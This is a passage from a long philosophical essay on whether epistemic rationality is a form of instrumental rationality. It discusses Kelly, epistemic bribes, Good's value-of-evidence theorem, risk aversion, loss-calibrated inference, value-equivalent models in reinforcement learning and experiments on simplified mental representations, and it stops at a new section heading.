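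The tests have to continue because an agent's choices can affect what it learns. In the market, the list of theorems grows in the same way whatever the prices are, but an agent that turns down a bet may never find out what it would have won. Without further tests, a good hypothesis that looked bad after a few unlucky trials could be rejected permanently. These tests needn't take up many rounds in the long run. An agent that tests a hypothesis in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on will test it infinitely often, but only 1,000 times in the first million rounds.

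The theory also handles cases where the environment contains a description of the agent. For example, a box might hold a prize only if a program simulating the agent predicts that it will leave the box alone. A logically omniscient agent knows its choice in advance. If it will take the box, it knows the box is empty and should leave it, but if it will leave the box, it knows the prize is there and should take it. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that logical omniscience creates such contradictions, and that the problem is important because players in a game try to predict each other. An agent that judges hypotheses by their past rewards doesn't need to know its own choice in advance.

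A folk theorem describes the strategies to which such agents can converge when they play games against each other. Folk theorems show that many patterns of play can be stable when players meet repeatedly, often including cooperation that neither player would choose in a single meeting. Two agents that meet the standard can therefore cooperate in one case and not in another, depending on which hypotheses they test and when.

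## Is epistemic rationality a form of instrumental rationality?

The accuracy argument for coherent credences assumes that an agent wants her credences to be close to the truth. Instrumentalists about epistemic rationality extend this idea to evidence, holding that believing what the evidence supports is rational because it is a good means to a goal, usually having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. In *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, Brössel, Eder and Huber quote the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who called the study of how we should form beliefs "the technology of truth-seeking" and a branch of engineering.

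If instrumentalists are right, all rationality is instrumental. An agent who skips a calculation to save time is then weighing one goal against another, as she does when she buys a cheaper coat. If they are wrong, she has reason to believe what her evidence supports, regardless of what she wants.

If epistemic rationality is a form of instrumental rationality, rational beliefs come from rules that tend to promote some goal. The goal is true belief on an intellectual version of this view, and whatever the agent wants on a practical version. The two versions usually give the same results, because someone who wants to eat or catch a train needs accurate beliefs about food and timetables. They can differ in the case of a man who has strong evidence that his wife is unfaithful but would be much happier believing that she is faithful.

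### Kelly's argument

In 2003 Thomas Kelly published an influential argument against the intellectual version. It has three premises:

1. If epistemic reasons are instrumental, a person has an epistemic reason to believe a claim only if believing the truth about it would serve a goal she actually has.
2. For many claims, people have no such goal.
3. Evidence can still give people epistemic reasons to believe those claims.

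It follows that epistemic reasons are not instrumental. Kelly gives examples of questions he doesn't care about, such as whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed and whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child. But if he happened to read in a reliable biography that Humphrey had a brother, he would have a reason to believe that Humphrey was not an only child.

Sometimes people even want to avoid the truth. Kelly tries not to find out how a film ends before he sees it. *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism* (Willoughby, 2022) discusses a similar case from Charles Côté-Bouchard. Max has missed the finale of his favourite series and plans to watch it after work. A colleague who thinks Max has already seen it shouts that a certain character dies. Max now has good evidence for something he wanted not to believe.

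### Does everyone have a goal of truth?

One reply is that Max does want the truth, but wants the suspense more. This might explain his case, but *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* points out that it doesn't explain the trivial ones. No one avoids learning about Humphrey's family to preserve suspense.

Another reply is that belief itself aims at truth, so anyone with a belief about Humphrey takes on that aim. Kelly answers that the aim of a heart is to pump blood, but people don't have the goal of pumping blood just because they have hearts. The biography would also give readers with no belief about Humphrey a reason to form one.

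Mark Schroeder's version of instrumentalism relies on the chance that a fact will matter later. You probably don't care what the state beverage of Delaware is, but a quiz show might one day offer you a million dollars for the answer. Kelly denies that true beliefs about such subjects would serve any goal he has. Even if Schroeder is right that there is such a chance, it seems to give a reason of the wrong strength. If the chance is one in a billion, knowing the answer is worth a tenth of a cent. Knowing the dose of a medicine might be worth far more. Yet someone with equally good evidence about the beverage and the dose should be equally confident of both.

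Michelle Dyke appeals to the goals of groups instead. A historian may not care about Humphrey's brother, but she belongs to a profession that wants to get such facts right. This explains why epistemic reasons don't depend on one person's wishes. Kelly's side can ask why a group's goal should bind a member who doesn't share it, and what happens to epistemic reasons when no group is interested in the question.

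The philosopher Stephen Grimm gives an example of such a question. Someone idly glances at a desk and concludes, on little more than a guess, that there are 18 motes of dust on it. If only important truths are valuable, an instrumentalist seems to have no grounds for criticising the guess. If all truths are valuable, so are true beliefs about dust, which Grimm finds deeply implausible. He answers that other people might need the information, and that we have an obligation to preserve whatever could help others reach their goals. *Against Epistemic Teleology* objects that we would then have an obligation not to crumple a sheet of paper, in case someone wanted it smooth.

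### An embedded goal

Willoughby defends instrumentalism without looking for a single goal that covers every case. He compares believing well with being healthy. Few people exercise purely for their health, but health helps with a career, a relationship or a game of basketball, so almost everyone has reason to stay healthy. He calls a goal of this kind an embedded goal. A person can have an embedded goal without knowing it, just as a child who wants to win at chess has reason to castle before learning that the move exists.

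Following one's evidence is useful in similarly varied ways. It makes a person better at getting what she wants, keeps her in practice for when the stakes are high, and lets other people trust what she tells them. Max has reasons of this kind too. If he refused to believe his colleague, the colleague might feel distrusted or lose respect for him.

Kelly's defenders can remove these goals from the example. Suppose that Max wants only to believe that the character survived. Many philosophers still judge that the colleague's remark gives him an epistemic reason to believe otherwise. Willoughby denies that it does, and holds that this Max is neither epistemically rational nor irrational. He thinks our contrary judgment comes from a heuristic of treating epistemic reasons as universal because they apply to almost everyone almost all the time. We similarly say that people should eat vegetables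 without adding "if you want to be healthy", although health would be no use to someone in so much pain that he wanted only to die.

Willoughby also thinks his opponents have to accept a suspicious coincidence. In his view, people learned to value evidence because following it is useful. If following evidence also matters for some unrelated reason, we were very lucky that the habit we learned for its usefulness was also the right one.

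This explains well why people care about evidence, but it explains less convincingly why the colleague's remark is a reason to believe that the character died. Suppose the colleague immediately regrets spoiling the ending and would be relieved if Max didn't believe him. Disbelief would now spare the colleague's feelings, but the remark is just as good evidence as before. Willoughby could reply that he is explaining why we should follow epistemic norms, not what those norms are. But then something other than usefulness may determine which belief the evidence supports.

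### Must an instrumental reason serve a goal one has?

Brössel and colleagues question the premise that instrumental reasons depend on a person's actual goals by comparing epistemic reasons with financial ones. There is a financial reason to buy a lottery ticket whenever buying it would maximise a person's expected gain, even if she has no interest in money. Similarly, there is an epistemic reason for Max to believe that the character died, because believing it would be a good means to the truth. Whether this reason has normative force for Max depends on whether truth is one of his goals.

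This gives instrumentalists the right answer about Humphrey. Kelly replies that only the goals a person actually holds can affect what is instrumentally rational for her. Brössel and colleagues accept this for what they call de facto rationality, which depends on all of a person's real goals. They think the man who is happier trusting his wife would be de facto rational to trust her but epistemically irrational. Likewise, they consider a generous person who gives away money with no hope of profit de facto rational but financially irrational.

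The difficulty is that almost any goal now defines a kind of rationality. Pouring petrol on the carpet is a good way to burn down a house, so it is rational with respect to arson, but nobody without that goal has to care. Brössel and colleagues answer that truth is the default goal of belief, as it is of assertion. Grimm's complaint about a similar view still seems fair. Calling someone's belief unjustified is usually a criticism of that person, whereas calling a donor financially irrational needn't be.

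They also use the accuracy argument to try to show that following the evidence is a means to truth. But they define the support that evidence gives a claim as the agent's own rational credence in it, and they treat coherence as enough to make credences rational. By this definition, someone with strange enough priors who has seen a hundred black ravens could expect a white one next and still be following her evidence. The argument therefore defends coherence, but it doesn't show that believing what the evidence supports in the stronger, objective sense is a means to anything.

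### Does evidence always give a reason?

Adam Leite challenged the remaining premise in 2007 by separating what a person's evidence supports from what she ought to believe. Even if she has excellent evidence about Humphrey's brother, forming an opinion might be pointless, and Leite thinks no one could fairly call her irrational for not forming one.

Kelly replied that having evidence for a claim already involves having a reason to think it true. Otherwise, someone could sensibly say that she had overwhelming evidence of rain but no reason to think it was raining, which sounds absurd. Brössel and colleagues suggest that this sounds absurd only because listeners assume the speaker has the default goal of truth.

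Leite and Kelly may both be right, because they focus on different things. A person's interests affect whether she should spend time thinking about Humphrey, but they don't seem to affect which answer her evidence supports.

### Epistemic bribes

An agent who wants only accuracy may still have to ignore her evidence to get it. Hilary Greaves showed this in 2013 with a case that Konek and Levinstein (2017) analyse in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. Emily walks through a garden and plainly sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x.

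If Emily believes her eyes, x is 1 and each of the other children has an even chance of coming out. The best she can do is to have a credence of 0.5 in each, which gives her a Brier score of 0.25 ten times over, or 2.5 in total. If she has a credence of 0 in the child in front of her, she scores 1 for that mistake. But all ten children will then certainly come out, so she can be certain of this and score 0 for the rest. In general, if she matches her other credences to the children's chances, her expected score is

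(1 − x)² + 10 × (1 − 0.5x) × 0.5x = 2.5 − 1.5(1 − x)²

This score falls steadily as x goes from 1 to 0. Lower scores are better, so an agent who cares only about total accuracy should set x to 0, even though that means denying something obviously true.

With n children in the summerhouse, Emily's inaccuracy score is n/4 if she believes there is a child in front of her and 1 if she denies it, so taking the bribe improves her overall accuracy only if n is greater than four. The threshold depends on how we measure accuracy, but Konek and Levinstein note that one could design a similar case for any measure.

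The standard accuracy arguments avoid this problem because they assume that the truth of a claim is independent of one's credence in it. Greaves dropped that assumption and tried several theories of rational credence, modelled on rival theories of practical choice. One version of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they cause, handled most of her cases well, but she found no theory that gave the intuitively right answer in all of them.

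Konek and Levinstein think that accuracy can still explain why Emily shouldn't take the bribe, as long as we distinguish adopting a set of credences from being in the state of having them. They borrow Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If he wants butter but picks up margarine, the mistake is in his action, whereas if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in her record. Actions are good if they make the world fit our desires, and beliefs are good if they fit the world.

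Taking the bribe is therefore a good action for Emily if all she wants is accuracy, but it leaves her in a bad epistemic state. Once she is certain that the ten children will come out and that there is no child in front of her, her inaccuracy score is 1. She should be able to see that credences of 1 in all eleven claims would score 0, although she can't adopt them without changing what the ten children do. Konek and Levinstein think epistemic rationality concerns the state rather than the action, so they judge Emily irrational for being certain that no child is in front of her.

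This verdict seems right, but it raises a problem for instrumentalism. Instrumental rationality is about choosing means, and Konek and Levinstein accept that the bribe is the best means to accuracy. To keep accuracy as the fundamental epistemic good, they give up the idea that a rational believer does whatever brings about the most of it.

### Trading one belief for another

In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, Berker (2013) raises a more general objection. He argues that theories that define what we should believe as whatever promotes the good almost always allow trade-offs. Utilitarians may accept harming one person to help five. The equivalent for belief is believing one obvious falsehood to gain five truths about something else. Berker thinks almost no one, even among philosophers whose theories imply such trade-offs, is willing to accept all of them.

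Even in ordinary cases, an unjustified belief can lead someone to many true ones. A student who believes, against all the evidence, that she is about to fail may study every night and learn a thousand facts as a result, but her belief that she will fail is still unjustified.

One way to limit the trades is to change the goal. According to *On The Priority Of Epistemic Rationality* (2010), Richard Foley takes the goal to be having true beliefs and no false ones right now. This rules out the student's bargain, because she learns the facts later. It doesn't rule out Emily's trade, because her credences about the summerhouse become more accurate at the same time as her credence about the child becomes less accurate.

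We could instead give each claim its own goal, so that a belief about the child is rational only if it is a good means to the truth about the child. Brössel and colleagues define epistemic rationality in roughly this way for single beliefs. This approach rules out Emily's bribe, but the accuracy argument they rely on adds up the scores for different claims, which allows a better score on one claim to make up for a worse score on another.

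*Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* describes another option, that we should believe what fits our evidence because doing so gives us the best chance of reaching the truth. This justification works in ordinary cases. In Emily's garden, though, fitting her credences to what she sees isn't the best way to be accurate overall, so the rule needs another justification there. *A pluralistic account of epistemic rationality* (Kopec 2018) still argues that epistemic rationality is practical rationality in pursuit of several epistemic goals, and replies to Berker's objection.

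### Are all reasons for belief practical?

Pragmatists about belief deny that there is a separate epistemic standard, so they don't need a special epistemic goal to explain it. Stephen Stich argued in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) that most people, on reflection, won't value true belief for its own sake. He proposed judging ways of thinking by how well they help people get what they do value. More recently, Susanna Rinard has argued that we should decide what to believe by the same standards we use to decide what to do. A pragmatist can accept that evidence nearly always matters, because ignoring it nearly always turns out badly.

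Suppose someone's evidence supports a credence of 0.05 in rain, and a rich eccentric offers her money to have a credence of 0.9. Pragmatists say the money is a reason to have the higher credence. Evidentialists, who think that only evidence can make a belief rational, say the money is a reason to do something that will raise her credence, such as visiting a hypnotist, but has no bearing on whether it will rain.

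The difference is clearer when she can change the facts. If the prize is for believing that her kitchen light is on, she can get up and turn it on. The prize is her reason for pressing the switch, but her reason for the belief is the light itself. In *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, Kelly examines ways of trying to control one's own beliefs and argues that the lessons carry over to attitudes such as regret, desire and fear. For example, a reward for not being afraid of a dog is a reason to take a sedative, but it doesn't make the dog less dangerous.

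A pragmatist can ask why anyone should care about the evidential standard when it conflicts with everything else she values. Sonnets also have rules, and most people have no reason to follow them. Some philosophers reply that there are facts about what a person epistemically ought to believe and what she practically ought to believe, but not about what she ought to believe overall. This reply preserves the evidential standard but leaves the person who has been offered the money without advice.

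Both sides can agree that she should see the hypnotist, and that her evidence still supports 0.05. But pragmatism can't replace evidence altogether. To decide whether to accept the offer she needs to know how likely the eccentric is to pay and how likely the hypnosis is to work. If she chose those credences for their benefits too, she would need yet more credences to estimate the benefits. At some point she has to rely on what her evidence supports. (The next section covers cases in which less accurate beliefs really do help an agent.)

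### Cluttering the mind

Everyone with limited attention has to choose what to think about. Gilbert Harman argued in the 1980s that we should avoid cluttering our minds with trivialities. Someone who believes that her ticket is in her coat can validly infer that it is in her coat or the moon is made of cheese. By adding 20 other claims, separately or in combination, she could draw over a million such conclusions. Her evidence supports all of them, but it would be foolish to use her limited attention to draw them.

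The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)* lists Harman's three reasons. Forming the beliefs wastes effort, storing them takes up limited memory, and a fuller memory makes it harder to find the belief one needs.

Harman's rule is a problem for anyone who thinks we must believe everything our evidence supports. The obvious solution is to make the requirement conditional. A person doesn't need to have any attitude to a claim, but if she has one, it should fit her evidence. This also fits Leite's remark that some questions would be pointless to take up.

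In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), Jane Friedman argued that a weaker norm can still conflict with the demands of inquiry. ("Zetetic" means relating to inquiry.) Suppose someone stands in the street counting the Chrysler Building's windows because she wants to know how many it has. To finish, she has to keep her attention on the windows for some time. Meanwhile, buses and pedestrians go by, giving her excellent evidence about many other things. A standard epistemic norm permits her to form any belief for which she has excellent evidence. But if she ought to do what answering her question requires, she ought not to form most of these beliefs.

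We could call the first norm epistemic and the norm of inquiry merely practical. Friedman doubts this is satisfactory, because someone counting windows is trying to gain knowledge, which is surely a concern of epistemology.

### Judging inquiry by its consequences

In *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Thorstad (2024) follows Simon in starting from how we should work out what to believe. He argues in The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)* that an inquiry is right if it promotes the most expected value given the agent's total evidence, and rational if the agent also pursues it for the reasons that make it right. A doctor who orders the best test because she enjoys using the scanner has chosen the right inquiry but is not pursuing it rationally.

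Suppose finishing the count is worth 10 to the woman in the street. Watching the traffic instead would give her 100 true beliefs that she values at 0.01 each, or 1 in total, so she should keep counting. If she were a traffic researcher and valued each belief at 0.2, the beliefs would be worth 20 and she should watch the traffic. What she sees supports the same conclusions about the buses in both cases.

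The theory is broader than the value of computation, which counts only improvements in the agent's choice, because Thorstad allows knowledge and understanding to be valuable in themselves. If an hour spent on a proof uses up time worth 3, changes no decision and gives the agent understanding worth 5, she can rationally spend the hour.

He also separates the standards for inquiry from the standards for belief. Asking a question for good reasons doesn't make the resulting belief rational, and a rational belief can result from an inquiry that wasn't worth making. His theory is therefore compatible with evidentialism. He applies the separation to friendship. Some philosophers think we owe our friends partiality in what we believe about them, but Thorstad thinks the partiality belongs in how we inquire. Someone who hears that a friend has stolen money might look harder for an innocent explanation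 than she would for a stranger. If she finds none, she doesn't have to believe he is innocent.

### Does the separation remove the conflict?

For the woman counting windows, it largely does. The answer to "What should I look into?" is "the windows". If she glances at a bus anyway and sees that it is red, the answer to "What should I believe about its colour?" is "that it is red". Her mistake is in what she looked into, not in what she believed. Being permitted to believe what her evidence supports doesn't imply that she should give it her attention.

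Forgetting is harder to classify. Under Harman's rule, we should also get rid of trivial beliefs we already have, and a conditional norm allows this because it applies only to the attitudes a person keeps. But Brössel and colleagues describe a husband who uses therapy to repress the belief that his wife is unfaithful, while keeping all the evidence for it. They think he is epistemically irrational. A conditional norm can't explain why, because he no longer has the belief, and a norm that required him to keep every belief his evidence supports would also require him to keep trivial ones. We could say that he must have an opinion on questions that matter to him, but then his interests help determine which beliefs he should have.

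It is also hard to say what a person's evidence supports. Calculating a remote digit of π can raise someone's credence in the right answer from 0.1 to 1 without any new observations of the outside world. If her evidence supports everything that follows from it logically, then it supported certainty before she did the calculation, and rationality again requires logical omniscience. If it supports only what a reasonable amount of thought would show, we need to know how much thought is reasonable.

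Thorstad argues that the consequences determine how much logical insight a limited agent needs. For example, how far a chess player should look ahead depends on what she gains by it. Similarly, the stakes would determine whether someone should calculate a digit of π.

An evidentialist can still insist that, until the agent has done the calculation, 0.1 is the right credence given the thinking she has done so far, whatever the stakes. But the stakes still affect how much thinking she ought to have done, and we can't say what her evidence supports after reasonable thought without settling how much thought is reasonable.

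## When does a limited agent do better with less accurate beliefs?

Suppose a patient has one of three diseases, and a doctor's evidence supports credences of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 in them. The mild treatment results in 100 units of harm if the patient has the third disease, and none otherwise. The strong treatment always results in 2 units. The mild treatment's expected harm is 0.05 × 100 = 5 units, so the doctor should give the strong one.

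Free information can never lower an ideal agent's expected utility. I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967 in answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence when one based on less is just as correct relative to its own evidence. Frank Ramsey had written a similar proof in the 1920s but never published it, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

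### Good's theorem

Suppose there is a free test for the third disease. It is positive for 90% of patients who have the disease and 10% of those who don't. Each entry below is the probability of a result multiplied by the expected utility of a treatment given that result:

| | Positive (14%) | Negative (86%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild treatment | −4.50 | −0.50 | −5.00 |
| Strong treatment | −0.28 | −1.72 | −2.00 |
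| Better of the two | −0.28 | −0.50 | −0.78 |

Without the test, the doctor has to choose one treatment for both columns, and the best she can do is −2. With the test, she can choose the better treatment in each column, which gives her −0.78.

The general proof works the same way. For each act a and possible result e, let

g(a, e) = Σ p(s) × p(e | s) × u(s, a), summed over all states s

An agent who chooses now gets the largest row total, and one who looks first gets the sum of the largest entries in each column. The theorem is that

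Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e)

To see why, let a* be the act she would choose without looking. For each result e, the best act in that column is worth at least g(a*, e), because a* is one of the options. Adding up the columns gives the inequality. The two sides are equal only if a* is still a best act after every possible result. A weaker test, positive for 60% of patients with the disease and 40% of those without, would be worthless because the doctor would choose the strong treatment after either result. A negative result would lower her credence in the third disease only to 3.4%, and the strong treatment is better whenever that credence is above 2%.

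The theorem is about expected utility, so it doesn't imply that every patient will benefit. With the first test, one patient in 200 has the third disease but tests negative. The doctor gives that patient the mild treatment, which results in a loss of 100 instead of 2.

### Where the theorem fails

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the proof's assumptions. One is that looking doesn't change the situation or the available acts. This assumption fails in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure that it is. The agent must also be certain that she will condition on the result and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who lacks this certainty because she expects her captor to put a worm in her brain that will make her believe the opposite of whatever she observes.

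The proof also assumes that the probabilities of states don't depend on which act the agent chooses, so it fails for evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's own act as evidence about the world. In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave the $1,000 in a transparent one. If the experimenter offers a free look inside the opaque box, an evidential decision theorist will presumably refuse. He knows he would take both boxes whatever he saw, which would be evidence that the opaque box is empty.

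Skyrms shows that the theorem also holds when an agent only thinks and makes no new observation, provided that she trusts her later credences, as a logical inductor comes to do. So if such thinking uses no resources, it can't lower her expected utility either.

For limited agents, however, thinking and gathering evidence usually take time, effort or money. If the first test costs more than the 1.22 it saves, the doctor shouldn't order it, which is the same comparison as in the value of computation. Good recognized this restriction when he extended his argument to evidence an agent already has. He treated that evidence as a record she can consult, but only if consulting it takes negligible time and effort. A doctor with a thousand pages of notes on a patient can't assume that reading them will be that quick or easy.

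Limited agents also make mistakes. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, accept that someone might reasonably avoid even free and relevant evidence if she is worried about misjudging it. Suppose the doctor uses the weaker test and wrongly treats a negative result as ruling out the third disease. She then gives the mild treatment to the 59% of patients who test negative, including some who have the disease (2% of all her patients). Her expected cost is 0.02 × 100 + 0.41 × 2 = 2.82, which is higher than if she had never used the free test.

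In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler describes a common view that apparent exceptions to Good's theorem just involve a hidden cost of learning. This explains many cases, but not those that involve aversion to risk.

### Refusing free evidence to avoid risk

Lara Buchak developed a theory in which an agent can give extra weight to bad outcomes. As Campbell-Moore and Salow explain, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², an improvement with a 50% chance counts for only a quarter of its value.

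Suppose an agent with r(x) = x² holds one of 100 lottery tickets, and her utility is proportional to money. Option 1 pays $1,000 whatever her ticket is. Option 2 pays nothing for ticket 1, $2,000 for tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 for the rest. Its value to her is

0 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1

She therefore prefers the safe $1,000. Suppose someone offers to tell her, for free, whether her ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, option 2 has a 10 in 11 chance of paying $2,000, which she values at about 1,653, so she will switch to it. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Accepting the information thus leads to the same payments as choosing option 2, which she values at 990.1, so by her own standard she does better to refuse the information. An agent who maximises expected utility would value option 2 at 1,090 and choose it with or without the information. Such an agent has no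 reason to refuse.

In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, Buchak (2010) traces such refusals to the risk of misleading evidence, meaning evidence that leads the agent to a worse choice than she would otherwise have made. An expected utility maximiser always finds that the possible benefits make up for this risk, but a more cautious agent may not. Such an agent needn't refuse all evidence. With r(x) = x², the doctor would still use the first test, because it improves her prospects from −2 to about −1.5.

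Buchak suggests that gathering evidence might be epistemically required even when it isn't practically rational. Campbell-Moore and Salow disagree, arguing that if caution about bad outcomes is rational, an agent can be cautious about accuracy too, and may then have an epistemic reason to avoid evidence that could leave her credence further from the truth. They leave open whether this justifies avoiding evidence or counts against that kind of caution. The disagreement is about attitudes to risk and would remain even if thinking took no time or effort.

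### Choosing what to leave out

Now suppose the doctor can hold only two of her three credences in mind. She drops one and scales up the other two so that they sum to 1.

If she cares only about accuracy, she should drop the third disease. Her credences become 0.53, 0.47 and 0, with an expected total Brier score of 0.549, compared with 0.545 for the full set. Dropping the second disease gives her 0.91, 0 and 0.09, with a much worse expected score of 0.917.

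But her choice of treatment depends on the third disease. If she drops it, the mild treatment seems to have no cost, so she gives it, and its true expected cost is 5. If she drops the second disease instead, her beliefs are less accurate, but the mild treatment seems to have an expected cost of 9.1, so she gives the strong one, which has a lower cost of 2.

This is a problem for the ideal division of labour between believing and choosing, which relies on every credence being available when the agent chooses. If she has to discard some credences, her utilities can't restore them.

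In 2011, the computer scientists Simon Lacoste-Julien, Ferenc Huszár and Zoubin Ghahramani applied this idea to Bayesian statistics, where exact credences are often too hard to compute. The usual approach is to choose, from a set of manageable probability distributions, the one closest to the exact distribution. Closeness is often measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In one of its two directions, the divergence here is minus the natural logarithm of the total probability of the diseases the doctor keeps. This divergence is 0.05 if she drops the third disease and 0.60 if she drops the second, so the standard method would drop the third. Their alternative, loss-calibrated inference, takes account of the losses from the decisions that an approximation leads to, so it would keep the third disease. A first version of the method did better than a standard approach on a classification problem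 where one kind of error was worse than the other.

To work out that she should drop the second disease, the doctor has to compare the treatments using all three, and by then she already knows which treatment to give. The solution, as with stopping rules, is to choose the simplification beforehand. For example, a textbook author could do the full calculation and teach a thousand doctors to check for only the first and third diseases.

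Exaggerating the third disease is also risky. If the strong treatment cost 7 instead of 2, the mild one would be better, because its expected cost is 5. A doctor who had dropped the second disease would still expect the mild treatment to cost 9.1 and would wrongly choose the strong one. A simplification that works for one set of costs can therefore fail when the costs change.

### Models that are wrong but equivalent

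The same idea applies to agents that plan several steps ahead. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards and can build a model that predicts what will happen after each action. Programmers usually train the model to predict as accurately as possible and then use it for planning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should build its model specifically for planning.

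The basic step in this kind of planning is a Bellman update. For a plan π and a function v that assigns a value to each situation, the update for situation s is

E[ r(s, A) + γ × v(S′) ]

Here A is the action chosen under the plan, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next situation and γ is a discount on later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for given sets of plans and value functions if they produce the same update for every pairing of a plan and a value function from those sets.

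Suppose a robot on ice slides left or right with equal probability, and either side is worth 10. A model in which it always slides left is wrong half the time, but it gives the correct average value of 10. If the robot's goal then changes so that the left side is worth 10 and the right side is worth nothing, the true average falls to 5, but the model still gives 10.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of adequate models shrinks as we add plans and value functions, until only the true model is left. Suppose there are 100 situations and four actions, the rewards are known, and the plans cover every action. With k independent value functions, adequate models can differ along at most 40,000 − 400k dimensions, so the model has to be exactly right when k = 100.

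They also show that the most accurate model an agent can represent may give wrong updates even when another model within its capacity gives perfect ones. They trained both kinds of model on the same data and limited the models' capacity to different degrees. On a grid of four rooms and in a simple game of catch, agents planning with value-equivalent models did better in every setting they report. The advantage shrinks as capacity grows, because an agent that could represent everything would not have to choose what to model.

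### Simplified maps in people

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested whether people simplify problems in a similar way. Their standard resembles resource rationality, but the cost is for the details someone represents instead of the time she spends planning:

value of a representation = utility of acting on a plan made with it − number of details in it

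A plan's value depends on how it works in the real world. If someone leaves the couch out of her mental picture of the living room, her path may look clear to her, but she will still bump into the couch.

In the first experiment, the researchers analysed data from 161 people who each steered a dot through twelve mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Every maze had seven obstacles, all visible. The model gives a penalty of 1 for each step and for each obstacle the person represents, so an obstacle is worth including only if ignoring it would add more than one step to the route. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and they generally gave higher ratings to the obstacles that the model was likely to include.

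People might remember an obstacle just because they passed it, so another experiment used mazes with obstacles that mattered for choosing the route but were far from it. Afterwards, 78 participants saw pairs of obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence, even after the researchers accounted for the answers of two control groups. One group had looked at the same patterns while doing an unrelated task, and the other had followed a trail of breadcrumbs through the maze without having to plan.

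In a third version, participants could see an obstacle only while their mouse was over it. They were more likely to look at the obstacles the model included, and looked at them for longer. The planning experiments had 825 participants in total. The researchers compared their model with ten other predictors, including an obstacle's distance from the goal and how often a standard search algorithm would run into it. For every measure, leaving out their model worsened the predictions more than leaving out any other predictor, with at most one exception. In the first experiment, the exception was an obstacle's distance from the route the person had taken, which mattered about twice as much as the model.

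This is good evidence that people attend to what their plans depend on, but weaker evidence that they hold false beliefs, since someone can ignore an obstacle without believing that it isn't there. The experiments also don't explain how people find a good simplification. To derive their predictions, Ho and colleagues used a computer to plan with each of the 128 combinations of the seven obstacles, which is far more work than planning once with all seven, and they don't suggest that people do this. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), which uses people's behaviour to estimate what they attend to, notes that earlier work on the model was limited to simple, discrete tasks.

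### Fitness and truth

The psychologist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues make the radical claim that evolution favours useful perceptions over true ones, and that even space and time may have little basis in reality. They compare perception to a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder may be stored far apart on the disk, and the folder is useful because it hides this.

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains the argument with a frog whose eggs hatch best at a medium salt level. Suppose salinity runs from 0 to 8, 4 is ideal, and a frog can perceive only four categories. An accurate frog divides the scale into 0–2, 2–4, 4–6 and 6–8. It can't distinguish a pool at 2.2 from one at 3.8, although the second is much better for its eggs. A frog whose four categories instead track only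 distance from the ideal can tell that the second pool is better. It can't distinguish 0.5 from 7.5, but those are equally bad for its eggs.

Hoffman's group supported the argument with simulated evolution. They gave artificial agents random ways of perceiving resources, let the agents choose which to collect, and bred the next generation mainly from the most successful, with occasional mutations. Agents that perceived only how useful a resource was came to dominate, and those that perceived resources accurately effectively died out.

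These agents had only one goal. Berke and colleagues point out that the frog may also want to eat fly larvae, the most nutritious of which live in fresh water. It then has to distinguish 0.5 from 7.5, which only the accurate frog can do. People have far more goals. A tree branch can be firewood, a weapon, a walking stick or a splint, and it looks much the same whichever use we have in mind. As the number of independent goals in the simulations increased, the difference between useful and accurate perception disappeared.

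The same thing happens to the doctor if we change the treatment costs. Suppose that she sees three equally common kinds of case. In each, the mild treatment costs 100 if the patient has one particular disease, but which disease this is varies. The strong treatment always costs 2, and she has to use the same simplified credences throughout:

| Disease she drops | Expected Brier score | Cost if third is dangerous | Cost if second is dangerous | Cost if first is dangerous | Total |
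|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Third | 0.549 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Second | 0.917 | 2 | 45 | 2 | 49 |
| First | 1.000 | 2 | 2 | 50 | 54 |

Dropping the third disease was the wrong choice for the original case, but it is by far the best simplification for all three together. The ranking by total cost now matches the ranking by accuracy. One extra goal wouldn't have been enough. If she saw only the first two kinds of case, dropping the first disease would be best, even though it gives her the least accurate credences of all. (Always giving the strong treatment would also cost 6, but that rule would fail if the strong treatment became expensive.)

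I find Berke and colleagues' argument against the claim that evolution always favours usefulness over truth convincing, but it depends on their agents perceiving the same way whatever their current goal. An agent that could switch to a different simplification for each goal with little effort would have less need for a single accurate one, and participants in the maze experiments changed what they attended to from one maze to the next. Accuracy is most valuable when an agent has to use the same beliefs for many purposes, or doesn't know what it will need them for.

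### Useful false beliefs

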